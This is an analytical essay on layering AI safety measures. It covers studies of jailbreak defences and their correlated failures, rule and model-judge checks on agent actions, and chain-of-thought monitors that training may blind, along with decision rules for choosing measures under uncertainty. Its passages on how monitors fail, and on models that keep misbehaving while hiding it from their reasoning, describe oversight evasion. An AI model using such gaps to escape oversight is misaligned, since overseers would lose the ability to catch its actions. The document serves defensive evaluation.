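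Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they deliberately left out monitoring and safety evaluations. Their seven techniques also don't include inoculation prompting or alignment pretraining. A lab could still use their list of conditions to examine whether any two measures it is considering might fail together, but it would need data to estimate how often they would.

### Seven jailbreak defences around one model

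Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, collected such data in August 2026. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training:

- two filters that examine the wording of a prompt;
- a guard model that classifies prompts and answers;
- two probes that read the model's internal activity at different depths;
- an added instruction that encourages refusal;
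- a system that runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote.

An automated attacker, which knew which safeguard it faced, tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The researchers ran each attack three times.

Without any safeguard, 74% of the attempts succeeded. The guard model cut this to 3%, and the voting system cut it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no detectable difference.

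For each of the 21 pairs of safeguards, the researchers then calculated how strongly success against one correlated with success against the other on the same request. As a baseline, they attacked the unprotected model repeatedly. The results of separate runs had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others.

| Pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate attacks on the unprotected model (baseline) | 0.56 to 0.66 |
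| 15 pairs without the guard model | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| 6 pairs with the guard model | 0.01 to 0.11 |

Five pairs exceeded the average baseline, but by at most 0.026, far too little for this experiment to detect. After the researchers adjusted for how easily the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17. The safeguards are therefore not independent, but most of their correlation comes from the requests and the model. This is close to what Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when some cases are hard for every layer. Replacing one of these safeguards with another would probably do little to reduce the overlap.

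### Layers that never fail and layers that never act

The guard model's low correlations mostly reflect how rarely it failed. If a layer never fails in a test, its correlation with another layer is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. If it fails only a few times, the correlation can be calculated but is very unstable. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2, a model with stronger safety training, where the guard model let through about 1% of attempts. The correlation between repeated attacks on the guard model was then −0.01 for two pairs of runs and 0.70 for the third. Overlap is therefore hardest to measure for the layers that rarely fail, which are the ones a lab most wants to rely on.

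A different automated attacker, which made far fewer attempts, exposed this problem. It succeeded 22% of the time against the unprotected Vicuna model and 19% of the time against the guard model. A lab that had tested only against the original attacker would have thought the guard model nearly perfect.

Safeguards that block nothing can wrongly appear to share a blind spot. When the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 adversarial prompts, one filter and one probe blocked none of them. Their failures had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other, but also with those of the unprotected model. A lab testing whether safeguards fail together should therefore include the unprotected model, so that it can recognize safeguards that had no effect.

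Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards in combination. The six safeguards other than the guard model together let through 57% of attempts, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member. Tests of each layer separately had suggested that the six-layer stack would let through only 47%, the share of requests that got past every layer. They attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but chance probably explains much of it. Each separate attack sometimes fails by chance, so fewer requests succeed in all six attacks than would succeed in a single attack. Judging by the baseline correlation, two attacks on the unprotected model would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, which is also what the separate tests predicted for the pair of probes.

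The results on harmless requests are better evidence of interaction between safeguards, because no attacker was involved. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were each refused by at least one safeguard. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398. The added instruction and the voting system both change what the model generates, and together they produced refusals that neither caused separately. A lab that relied on separate tests would have badly underestimated the burden on users.

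These experiments used small, old models, single messages and one list of harmful requests. On Llama-2, the attacker succeeded so rarely (about 15% of the time) that the baseline ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 and the pairs could not be compared. The study's method for measuring overlap is careful, but its correlations may not apply to a frontier lab's safeguards.

### Rules and models that check an agent's actions

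In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), Yang asked whether two very different kinds of check fail independently. An AI agent can delete a database or publish a password with a single command, so developers often check each action before it runs. Yang tested 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of the action, and four language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They assessed 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

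| Pair | Missed separately | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. Two layers that fail independently count as 2. The two judges in the table count as ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3.

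The pattern held across the other pairs. Under a strict count that treats referring an action to a person as a miss, the rules plus one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers, while two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44. The median correlation was 0.01 for pairs that included the rules and 0.43 for pairs of judges. Adding a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did not help because its errors overlapped with the other judges' errors about as much as those judges' errors overlapped with one another.

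A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Under the strict count, adding the rules to three judges caught 17 to 28 harmful actions that the judges had missed, depending on which three were used. Adding a fourth judge instead caught 0 to 13. Yang then extended the rules to cover cloud computing, which cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The extension added nothing to any group of three judges, because each group had already caught every additional case.

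Yang detected no correlation between rules and judges but does not claim to have shown that they are independent. For one pair, the data were compatible with anything from a moderate negative association to a very strong positive one. A test planned in advance to show that any association was small failed for all four pairs. The test cases may also have favoured the rules, because the rules' developers had tuned them on one of the three collections and corrected them using another. On the third, which covered less familiar systems, the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions. On a set of code snippets from another team, the pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

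The results are fairly good evidence for combining rules with a model judge to catch an agent's ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence that the combination would stop a deliberate attack. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could avoid them.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

Research on other tasks also finds that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different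 companies.

When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. It therefore overrated weaker models, and in some cases it overrated those from its own company even more. A lab that uses one of its own models to monitor another may have the same problem.

Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as

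*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. For three frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, and the three were worth about 1.4. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts.

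The errors of frontier and small open models had a correlation of 0.07. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok judges alone. As with layers, a judge can make too many errors for its diversity to compensate.

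In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote on one dataset and better on two others. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. If they had judged independently, such agreement would almost never have been wrong.

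Errors in the reference answers may exaggerate these overlaps. If a benchmark marks the wrong answer as correct, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. For a judge that is right 92% of the time, even a few bad labels could make up a large share of its apparent errors. Kohli's questions also include many on which people disagreed. But Yang's study found a similar amount of overlap on harmful commands, so bad labels probably don't explain all of it. A lab should test a monitor from another company before treating it as independent.

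### When one technique weakens another

One technique can also change how well another works. The clearest concern involves monitors, such as OpenAI's, that check a model's visible reasoning (the text it writes while working towards an answer) for signs of misconduct. If a lab penalises the model whenever its reasoning looks bad, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving without writing about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that training directly on the reasoning could make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

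The paper also describes a less obvious route, in which a lab never penalises a model's reasoning but reads it to find flaws in the training tasks, fixes them and trains again. Over many rounds, this may still select for models whose reasoning reveals less. Repeated audits in Anthropic's bumpers approach create a similar selection pressure.

Two techniques that each reduce harm can work less well together than one of them does alone. In an invented example, an unprotected model would take 100 harmful actions, a training fix alone would prevent 30 of them, and a monitor alone would stop 80. If the fix makes the model's reasoning less informative, so that the monitor stops only half of the remaining 70 actions, 35 get through, compared with 20 under the monitor alone. The pair beats the monitor alone only if the monitor stops more than about 71% of the actions that remain after the fix.

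This damage may be reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. They added a training stage that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's final output, which restored most or all of what the monitors had lost. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), researchers deliberately rewarded a model for writing reasoning that a monitor would reject as too incomplete to solve an arithmetic problem. When they also rewarded informative reasoning, the model showed more of the necessary steps. Researchers had set up the models in both studies to have the problem, so the repair may work less well on a frontier model that developed it unnoticed.

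Anwar and colleagues also say that synthetic training documents can weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. Alignment pretraining relies on such documents. Nobody has shown that documents about well-behaved AI systems have this effect, but a lab that adds them and monitors reasoning would be wise to check.

Training can also weaken tools that read a model's internal activity, as the probe penalties tested by Wong and colleagues may have done.

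### When techniques add up, and by how much

Some combinations do better than either technique alone. *Deep Ignorance* combined data filtering with circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it deals with a dangerous subject. A filtered model can still use information about biological threats if someone supplies it. Circuit-breaking can prevent that, but its effects quickly wore off when the researchers trained the model further on harmless text. The effects of filtering lasted through both that training and long attempts to teach the model the missing knowledge.

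The two techniques together resisted some attacks better than either did alone and performed about as well on the other tests. However, every model failed a test that targeted both weaknesses at once, so combining the techniques helps much less against an attacker who combines methods than against one who uses a single method.

The same researchers tried to strengthen filtering by adding training documents with false information about biological threats. This did not improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the dangerous material. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

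Evidence that alignment pretraining, in which a model reads about well-behaved AI systems, complements later training is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that a model with both did much better than a model with later training alone. But later training did not improve the score of the model that had already had alignment pretraining, and on some tests its score fell slightly. The researchers suggest this is because their later training concentrated on refusing dangerous requests, while their questions were about deception and seeking power. Later training may still have helped with harms that the questions did not measure.

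Tice and colleagues also found that a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems at first chose harmful actions more often than a model trained on ordinary text, but chose them less often after later training. They suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to target. A lab that had tested only the base models would have been wrong about which one would end up safer.

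Filtering and good examples show most simply why a lab cannot predict the combined effect of two techniques by adding their separate effects. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this by 14 percentage points, and adding good examples reduced it by 36. Together these would be a reduction of 50 points, which is impossible from a starting rate of 45%. It makes more sense to multiply the shares of harmful choices that remained. Filtering left 69% and good examples left 20%, so together they should leave 14%, for a rate of about 6%. In fact, the model with both had a rate of roughly 9%, about the same as with good examples alone, so filtering added little.

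In general, if a model without either technique does an amount of harm *H*, then

harm with A and B = *H* × (share left by A) × (share left by B when A is already in place).

Testing techniques A and B separately shows how much harm B leaves when A is absent. That share can be larger or smaller when A is present, because A may have already removed the harm B would have prevented, or changed the model in a way that helps or hinders B. To measure B's effect alongside A, a lab has to test B on a model that already has A, ideally in a factorial experiment, which compares neither technique, each alone, and both together.

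## How should a lab decide when it cannot assign probabilities?

Even a lab that has tested how its techniques combine will be unsure how well they will work on its next model. Its choice then depends partly on the rule it uses to handle uncertainty. Suppose a lab can afford either T, the cheap training fix, or M, the costlier monitoring system. Each leads to a loss, which combines the price of the measure with the harm it fails to prevent:

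| Measure | Loss if training effects generalise | Loss if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 8 |
| M | 5 | 6 |

The numbers are invented, and one unit could stand for ten million dollars. T is much better than M if T's effects generalise. M's loss is large and nearly the same whether or not they do.

### Expected loss

Let *p* be the probability that training effects do not generalise. The expected losses are

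T: 1(1 − *p*) + 8*p* = 1 + 7*p*

M: 5(1 − *p*) + 6*p* = 5 + *p*.

T has the lower expected loss if *p* is below 2/3, and M does if *p* is above it. At 50%, for example, T's expected loss is 4.5 and M's is 5.5. The lab only needs to know which side of 2/3 *p* is on, so disagreement among careful estimates matters if they run from 40% to 90% but not if they all lie between 10% and 50%.

When each measure is better in one of the two states, the probability at which the choice flips is

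*p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is T's advantage if training effects generalise (here 4) and *b* is M's advantage if they don't (here 2). The flip point therefore depends on the losses, which may also be guesses. If T's loss in the bad state were 12 instead of 8, the choice would flip at 40%. If it were 104, the choice would flip at about 4%. When failure could be catastrophic, a lab may learn more from examining its estimate of the damage than from refining its estimate of *p*.

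### Worst loss and largest regret

Two older rules need no probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, the lab finds the largest loss each measure could produce and chooses the measure with the smallest one. The largest loss is 8 for T and 6 for M, so the lab chooses M.

Under the minimax-regret rule, the lab compares each loss with the best it could have achieved in the same state. Regret is the difference:

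| Measure | Regret if effects generalise | Regret if they do not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| M | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The lab now chooses T. The two rules disagree because the lab loses at least 6 units in the bad state whatever it chooses. The worst-case rule counts T's full loss of 8, while the regret rule counts only the 2 units that the lab could have avoided by choosing M.

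Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, prefers minimax regret to maximin for public policy. A choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best available in every state, which he considers desirable. He notes that the two rules are equivalent when the best achievable result is the same in every state. That condition does not hold in AI safety, because a model that is hard to align will cause trouble whichever measure the lab chooses.

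### Ellsberg's urns

Neither rule accounts for how people respond to unknown probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a correct bet pays $100. Ellsberg found that people often preferred a bet on red to a bet on black, but the same people preferred a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow".

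No set of probabilities fits both answers. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely than black. The other two bets both win on yellow, so preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely than red. Both preferred bets have known chances of winning, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

The answers also violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two options give the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them. Some of Ellsberg's respondents, including Savage, kept their answers after Ellsberg explained the conflict. Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, but later experiments found a similar dislike of unknown odds among actuaries, managers and business owners.

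This is evidence about how thoughtful people choose, but it doesn't settle how they should choose. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, objected that someone with these preferences should also prefer a coin toss between the two favoured bets to a coin toss between the two rejected ones. Yet both coin tosses give a 50% chance of winning, whichever ball is drawn.

Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for a quality of information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. He expected ambiguity to be high for the results of research and development and for the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. A safety team has to predict similar things. M resembles the bet on red because its expected loss stays between 5 and 6 for any *p*, while T's ranges from 1 to 8.

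### A range of probabilities

The bets in each of Ellsberg's pairs are equally good under the worst-case and regret rules, because their worst results and largest regrets are the same. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave a formal basis to a rule that does explain the answers. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities that seem possible, works out each option's expected result under all of them, and judges the option by the worst of these. Under this rule, red is better than black because the chance of winning on black could be as low as zero, and "black or yellow" is better than "red or yellow" because the chance of winning on "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3.

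For the lab, the rule means choosing the measure whose highest expected loss over the range is smallest:

| Range for *p* | T's highest expected loss | M's highest expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | T |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 | T |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 7.3 | 5.9 | M |
| 0 to 0.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 | M |
| 0 to 1 | 8 | 6 | M |

With a single probability, this rule is the same as the expected-loss rule, and with a range from 0 to 1, it is the same as the worst-case rule. For ranges in between, only the highest probability matters here, because both measures do worse when training effects fail to generalise. This can produce odd choices. With a range of 0 to 0.7, the lab chooses M because M has the lower expected loss at 0.7, even though its advantage is never more than 0.2 units and T has the lower expected loss across almost all of the range, by as much as 4 units.

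Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from weaker axioms than the usual ones for expected utility. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which holds that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. A lab that rejects this axiom has no particular reason to follow the rule.

Another difficulty is that a range doesn't show why it is wide. A safety team that reports "0.5 to 0.9" may have weak evidence, or it may have decent evidence and be cautious. The rule leads to the same choice in both cases, so a manager can't tell whether more research would narrow the range.

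### Weighing estimates that disagree

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, tried to separate what a decision-maker believes from how much the decision-maker dislikes ambiguity. In an earlier draft, Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager whose experts report different chances that a venture will succeed, and who trusts some of the experts more than others. An option's value is

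*V* = E<sub>μ</sub>[φ(E<sub>π</sub>[*u*])].

The inner term is the option's expected utility if a particular expert's probability, π, is right. The function φ transforms this utility, and the outer term averages the transformed values, weighting each expert by the manager's trust in them, μ. If φ is a straight line, the manager averages the experts' probabilities. If φ is concave (bends downwards), an option loses value when the experts' probabilities imply very different expected utilities for it.

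Suppose the lab trusts two experts equally. One puts *p* at 0.2 and the other at 0.9. T's expected loss is 2.4 according to the first expert and 7.3 according to the second, and M's is 5.2 or 5.9. Taking utility as minus the loss, the lab can use the form φ(*x*) = −(1/α)e<sup>−α*x*</sup>, in which a larger α means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. The table gives the certain loss that would be exactly as bad as each option:

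| Dislike of ambiguity, α | T | M | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4.85 | 5.55 | T |
| 0.1 | 5.15 | 5.56 | T |
| 0.25 | 5.56 | 5.57 | T, barely |
| 0.5 | 6.08 | 5.58 | M |
| Extremely large | 7.3 | 5.9 | M |

The last row is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion. With their model, a lab can choose a less extreme level of aversion and tell whether two teams disagree about the evidence or about how cautious to be.

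The model also requires a lab that could not choose one probability to put weights on several, and to choose α as well. No experiment will reveal whether α should be 0.1 or 0.5. *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) uses two thought experiments to question whether the model separates ambiguity from the attitude towards it, though the model's defenders reply that it handles both experiments well. For a lab, the model is probably most useful as a check. If the lab would make the same choice for every α that anyone involved would defend, it doesn't need to settle on a value.

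### Options that hold up across many scenarios

Robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed for long-term planning, starts from the options instead of the probabilities. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which the plan misses its goals, revise it to cover those conditions and test it again. The decision-makers then choose among the remaining plans, knowing the conditions in which each one fails. The aim is to find an option that does acceptably in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

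The original loss table leaves out the possibility that the monitor has a serious blind spot. Suppose a blind spot would add 3 to M's loss:

| Scenario | T | M |
|---|---|---|
| Effects generalise, no blind spot | 1 | 5 |
| Effects do not generalise, no blind spot | 8 | 6 |
| Effects generalise, blind spot | 1 | 8 |
| Effects do not generalise, blind spot | 8 | 9 |

If the lab can accept a loss of up to 6, T is acceptable whenever its effects generalise, and M is acceptable whenever it has no blind spot. The lab can then ask which condition it has better reason to expect, and whether it can repair either measure. It might find that giving the monitor a second source of data removes most of the blind spot at little expense. The lab would not find this improvement by applying the other rules, because they only rank options already listed.

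The example also shows a weakness in the worst-case rule. An analyst thought of another way for M to fail, which raised M's worst loss to 9. T's is still 8, so the choice moves from M to T. A lab that has studied one measure more closely than the other will have a longer list of that measure's faults, and may reject it for that reason.

Robustness also depends on a number, the largest loss the lab considers acceptable. In the original two scenarios, a limit of 6 favours M, which stays within it in both. A limit of 4 favours T, which stays within it in one scenario, while M exceeds it in both. At a limit of 8, both measures pass in both scenarios. Counting the scenarios in which a plan succeeds also treats them as equally likely unless the analysts weight them, and those weights would be probabilities.

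Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, apply similar thinking to when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. They recommend investments that are useful whether this happens in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and, for frontier labs, safety research. If a policy makes sense on only one timeline, they want decision-makers to reassess it as evidence arrives. This is sensible advice about general capacity, but it wouldn't help much with T and M, because nearly every plan benefits from better evaluation and the lab would still have to choose what to deploy.

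### How a worst-case rule can make evidence useless

Suppose the lab has a test of whether T's effects generalise, and the test is right 95% of the time in either state. The lab could adopt T after a good result and M after a bad one. Its average loss would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 if the effects generalise, and 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 8 = 6.1 if they don't. If it ignored the test and chose M, its worst loss would be 6. Because 6 is less than 6.1, a lab following the worst-case rule would ignore a free and very accurate test. Doing so would raise its average loss by 3.8 if the effects generalise and lower it by only 0.1 if they don't.

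Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general result of this kind for a policy-maker who must keep the status quo or adopt a new policy, using data that might not reveal which is better even in unlimited amounts. A lab that has tested a technique only on small models is in much the same position. By the worst-case rule, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is optimal if the status quo can do as badly in states where the new policy would be no improvement as it can in any state.

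In states where the new policy is no better, no plan for using the data can do better than keeping the status quo. Any plan's worst result is therefore at least as bad as the status quo's worst result in those states. If that is also the status quo's worst result overall, no plan has a better worst result than always keeping the status quo.

The condition holds for T and M if M is the status quo, because M's worst loss occurs when T would be even worse. It fails if T is the status quo, because T's worst loss occurs exactly when M would help. The result therefore does not justify inaction by a lab with weak safeguards, because a better safeguard might prevent that lab's worst outcomes.

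A lab can avoid the problem by starting with a range of probabilities that excludes 0 and 1. Suppose it starts with a range of 0.5 to 0.9, gets a good result from the 95% test and updates every probability in the range. The new range is about 0.05 to 0.32, and the lab switches from M to T. If it had started with a range of 0 to 1, the range would remain 0 to 1 after any number of good results.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) discuss a related objection, that the worst-case rule focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. Suppose the lab adds a third state, in which a disaster happens whatever the lab does, with a loss of 100 under T and 101 under M. The worst-case rule now selects T because of that one-unit difference. The regret rule still selects T, whose largest regret is 2, because the 100 units lost under either measure cancel out.

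Reasoning from worst cases also raises a practical worry. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can use the possibility of catastrophe to defend almost any additional spending on precautions, although the money has other uses. A lab comparing two safety measures has a further problem, because a determined critic can usually describe a catastrophe that either of them would miss.

### How an option nobody chooses can change the choice

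The regret rule makes much better use of the 95% test. If the lab follows the test, its largest average regret is 0.2, compared with 2 for always choosing T. The main objection to this rule is that its choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available.

Suppose a colleague proposes R, a set of severe access restrictions. R loses 9 if training effects generalise, because the restrictions destroy much of the model's value for no reason, and 3 if they don't. The best achievable loss in the bad state falls from 6 to 3, which changes the regrets:

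| Measure | Regret if effects generalise | Regret if they do not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| M | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| R | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The lab now chooses M. Adding R to the list has reversed the choice between T and M, even though neither has changed and the lab does not want R. An employee who preferred M could exploit this by proposing an option that nobody would adopt.

Supporters of the rule can reply that R is not irrelevant, because it shows that a loss of 3 was achievable in the bad state. People who review the lab's decision after an accident will ask what else it could have done. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, proposes identifying ambiguity by this kind of dependence on other options. The dependence is easier to accept if the lab fixes its list of measures before calculating regrets and includes only those it could carry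 out.

The regret rule may also not give a single answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a government that must decide on a policy using estimates from other countries. It assumes that the policy's effect at home differs from its effect in the most similar country by at most *D*. If *D* is below about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, the single best rule is to adopt the policy when a weighted average of the estimates is positive. If *D* is larger, infinitely many rules are equally good, and all of them sometimes leave the decision partly to chance. Two such rules can lead to noticeably different recommendations from the same data.

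*D* is how much a technique's effect might change between the model in the published experiment and the lab's own model. *D* is usually large, so a lab using the regret rule should expect to hedge somewhat, either by a weighted coin toss or by splitting the budget, unless the published effect is large enough to outweigh the possible change.

### Does every choice imply a probability?

Bayesians hold that a rational person's uncertainty can always be expressed as probabilities, which their choices reveal. Ellsberg traces this view to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who measured a belief by how far someone is prepared to act on it. A lab that chooses M over T is acting as though *p* were at least 2/3. A Bayesian would ask whether anyone at the lab believes *p* is that high and, if not, why the lab chose M.

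The argument is strong when there are only two measures and two states. The worst-case rule then leads to the same choice between T and M as assuming *p* = 1. The regret rule leads to the same choice as assuming *p* = 0.5, so a lab that uses it to avoid guessing a probability still acts as if it had guessed 50%. This equivalence holds for any losses, as long as each measure is better in one of the states.

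With R on the list, this no longer works. T has the lowest expected loss if *p* is below about 62%, and R has the lowest if *p* is above that. M does not have the lowest expected loss at any value of *p*, yet the worst-case and regret rules both select it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a range of 0.5 to 0.9 also selects M, although R comes very close.

A Bayesian would call this a mistake and could point to a lottery that gives T a 55% chance and R a 45% chance. Its expected loss is 4.6 if training effects generalise and 5.75 if they don't, which is lower than M's in both cases. The reply is that the lottery would still leave the lab with either T, which could lose 8, or R, which could lose 9, whereas M never loses more than 6. Raiffa's objection to Ellsberg's respondents raises the same question of whether a gamble that is better on average should satisfy someone who gets only one outcome.

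Critics of the Bayesian view also argue that a made-up number hides ignorance. The traditional way to express complete ignorance is to give every possibility the same probability. If the two possibilities are that the effects generalise or that they do not, *p* is 50% and the lab chooses T. But somebody could divide the failures into three kinds: good behaviour does not carry over to tool use, to long tasks or to other languages. With four equally likely possibilities, *p* becomes 75% and the lab chooses M, even though it has learned nothing new.

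Manski expresses a similar concern in general terms with the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible it is. An estimate that *p* is exactly 0.6 gives a definite answer, but the lab may soon forget how little evidence supported it. Bayesians can fairly reply that a careful analyst would never assign equal probabilities so mechanically, and would report how the result changes with the estimate. Much of the practical disagreement disappears once analysts do that. It remains when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the flip point, and the lab then has to decide how cautious to be.

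### Where the rules agree

An option is dominated if it is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. None of the rules ranks a dominated option above that alternative, but some can tie the two. For example, a measure that lost 6 in both states would have the same worst loss as M and would also pass an acceptable-loss limit of 6, even though M loses only 5 if training effects generalise. A lab can therefore discard dominated options before it applies any rule, without discussing probabilities. This does not change the regrets of the remaining options, because the alternative does at least as well as the dominated option in every state.

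Discarding dominated options works on a short list of fixed measures with known losses, but it can fail to narrow the choice when a lab must decide how to act on data. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, in the problems they study, no rule for turning data into a decision is dominated, however eccentric the rule. The same data could come from a world where the new policy helps or from one where it harms, and any rule that adopts the policy more readily does better in the first world and worse in the second. A lab extrapolating from weak evidence will therefore often need a judgement about probabilities, or about caution, before it can rule anything out.

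Whichever rule it uses, a lab can publish its estimated losses, the probability at which its choice flips, the range of estimates from people who know the evidence, and the rule it used if that range includes the flip point. For T and M, the lab would report that T is better unless training effects are more than two-thirds likely not to generalise, and that this threshold falls to 40% if the loss from T's failure would be 12 instead of 8. An outside reviewer who disagreed could then identify which number was wrong, which would not be possible if the lab reported only that it chose M "out of caution".

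## Should a lab spread its budget or concentrate it?

A lab can sometimes split its budget between the training fix T and the monitoring system M, even though the rules for choosing between them treat the decision as all or nothing. Charles Manski, the economist who prefers minimax regret for public policy, argues that someone who doesn't know which of two options is better often has good reason to use both.

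### Manski's argument for splitting

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everyone and kills all who go untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Everyone needs treatment at once, so there is no time for a trial. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save everyone or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. Manski thinks people could reasonably defend either policy, but only the split rules out everyone dying.

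The same reasoning works with regret. Suppose the lab sends a share δ of its cases to M and the rest to T. M loses 4 units more than T if training effects generalise, and T loses 2 units more than M if they don't. The lab's regret is therefore

4δ if training effects generalise, and 2(1 − δ) if they do not.

Raising δ increases regret in the good state and reduces it in the bad one, so the maximum regret is lowest where the two are equal, at δ = 1/3. The maximum regret there is 4/3, compared with 2 if the lab uses only T and 4 if it uses only M.

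In general, M's share is *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is T's advantage in the good state and *b* is M's advantage in the bad one. This is one minus the probability at which the choice between T and M flips. If T's loss in the bad state were 12 instead of 8, M's share would rise from a third to 60%. If the loss were 104, M's share would be about 96%. The lab can use the formula without estimating a probability, but M's share depends heavily on the lab's estimate of the damage.

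One of Manski's examples has the same weakness. Pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under a district's existing curriculum, and nobody knows whether the average under a new programme would be 0 or 4. The formula assigns (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5% of pupils to the new programme. If the best plausible result were 3 years, that share would fall to 10%.

The lab's other rules give no reason to split between T and M. Expected loss is linear in δ, so the best share is 0 or 1 unless the two options tie. The worst-case rule assigns every case to M. At a 50% chance that training effects don't generalise, the one-third split has an expected loss of 4.83, compared with 4.5 for T alone, so reducing the lab's largest regret raises its expected loss by a third of a unit. CeMMAP's *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023), the slides from a class Manski taught, adds that a planner who maximises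 expected welfare may also split if large losses are weighted more than proportionally. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) similarly finds that under many rules that transform regret, for example by squaring it, the best policy always treats only part of the population.

Splitting also changes the argument about R, the severe access restrictions. A lottery between T and R would leave the lab with only one of them. If the lab has many cases and sends 55% through T and 45% through R, its average loss per case equals the lottery's average loss, which is lower than M's loss in both states. The lab can then discard M without estimating any probability.

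### Where a lab can split

The argument holds only if there are many cases, what happens in one doesn't affect the others, and losses add up across cases. Manski (2005) states similar conditions in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*: each person's treatment affects only that person, and welfare depends on the average outcome.

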